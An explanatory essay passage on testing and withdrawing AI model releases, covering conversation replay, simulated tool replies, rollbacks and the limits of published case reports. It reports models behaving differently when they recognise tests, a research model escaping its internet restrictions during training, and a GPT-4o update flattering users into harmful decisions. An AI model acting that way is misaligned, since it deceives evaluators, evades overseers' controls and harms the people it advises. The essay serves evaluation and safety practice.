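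Replay looks more like real use than ordinary tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests that a model can recognise may therefore rank candidates correctly but give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

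Agents are harder to replay because they use tools. A candidate that tries to delete a file during a replay can't be allowed to delete the real one, so another language model has to simulate the computer's reply. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a collection of past replies and read-only access to some services, a judge mistook its output for the real thing 49.5% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. Without any of these, the rate was 11.6%. However, the simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice things that this one missed.

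A sample of conversations can also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

Replay could have helped catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because its sample would have included people asking for personal advice. But the grader would have had to measure more than whether users would like the answers. Replaying single answers also can't show how a person changes over weeks of flattery.

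OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally can't see the private conversations behind these forecasts. They can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replay forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

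### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine on the withdrawn version's advice. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people acted on such advice.

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Stopping the run could not recall anything the model had already sent. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that the company resumed training after cutting off their internet access.

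A company can limit the lasting damage if it has recorded which version made each decision. The hypothetical payment processor could use the champion to rescore every payment that a withdrawn challenger approved, then look first at those the champion would have blocked. It might be in time to stop some goods from being shipped. An agent's developer could require permission before the agent deletes files or sends money, so that fewer mistakes need reversing.

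Data from a bad version also remain after it is withdrawn. Thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers would train the next model to flatter unless OpenAI removed them, and OpenAI doesn't mention doing so in either of its accounts. When someone resumed an old conversation after the rollback, the restored model continued from a history of flattering answers. Conversations sampled for replay can contain a bad version's answers too. If that version was in service for four days of a 30-day sample, about 13% of the conversations would contain them, though developers can filter those out by version number.

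People and programs can also adapt to a version before it is withdrawn. Thieves may have learned which purchases get through, and staff may have stopped checking a model that seemed reliable. Even a correct repair can make existing settings unsuitable. When Anthropic replaced the faulty method for choosing words, it warned that a few customers might need to readjust the setting that controls how many candidate words Claude considers.

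### What case reports can show

The GPT-4o update shows that a model can pass offline tests, please users in an A/B test and still be unfit for release. We also know from this case that OpenAI's testers were uneasy before the launch. But we can't tell from one case how often such failures happen or how many the same safeguards prevent.

Published cases can make safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose a company produces 40 bad updates. Tests stop 30, monitoring catches six before customers notice, and customers discover four. If the company explains only those four, every published case will involve an update that passed the tests and led to complaints. Readers might conclude that testing is useless, although it stopped three-quarters of the bad updates.

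Selection can also work the other way. OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference and after a series of security incidents, when it had good reason to show restraint. Other companies may stop releases just as often and never mention it.

The details a company gives also depend on when it is writing. In early September, Anthropic said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025). In its postmortem about a week later, it reported 16% for the worst hour. Both can be accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

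Companies usually end their accounts of a withdrawn model with a list of new safeguards, and they could test those safeguards on the failure that prompted them. OpenAI could run its sycophancy tests on both the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the version it restored, and publish the results together. If the withdrawn update fails and the restored version passes, the tests can at least detect the known fault. A company that kept all its withdrawn versions would gradually collect bad challengers, which it could use to check every change to its release gate.
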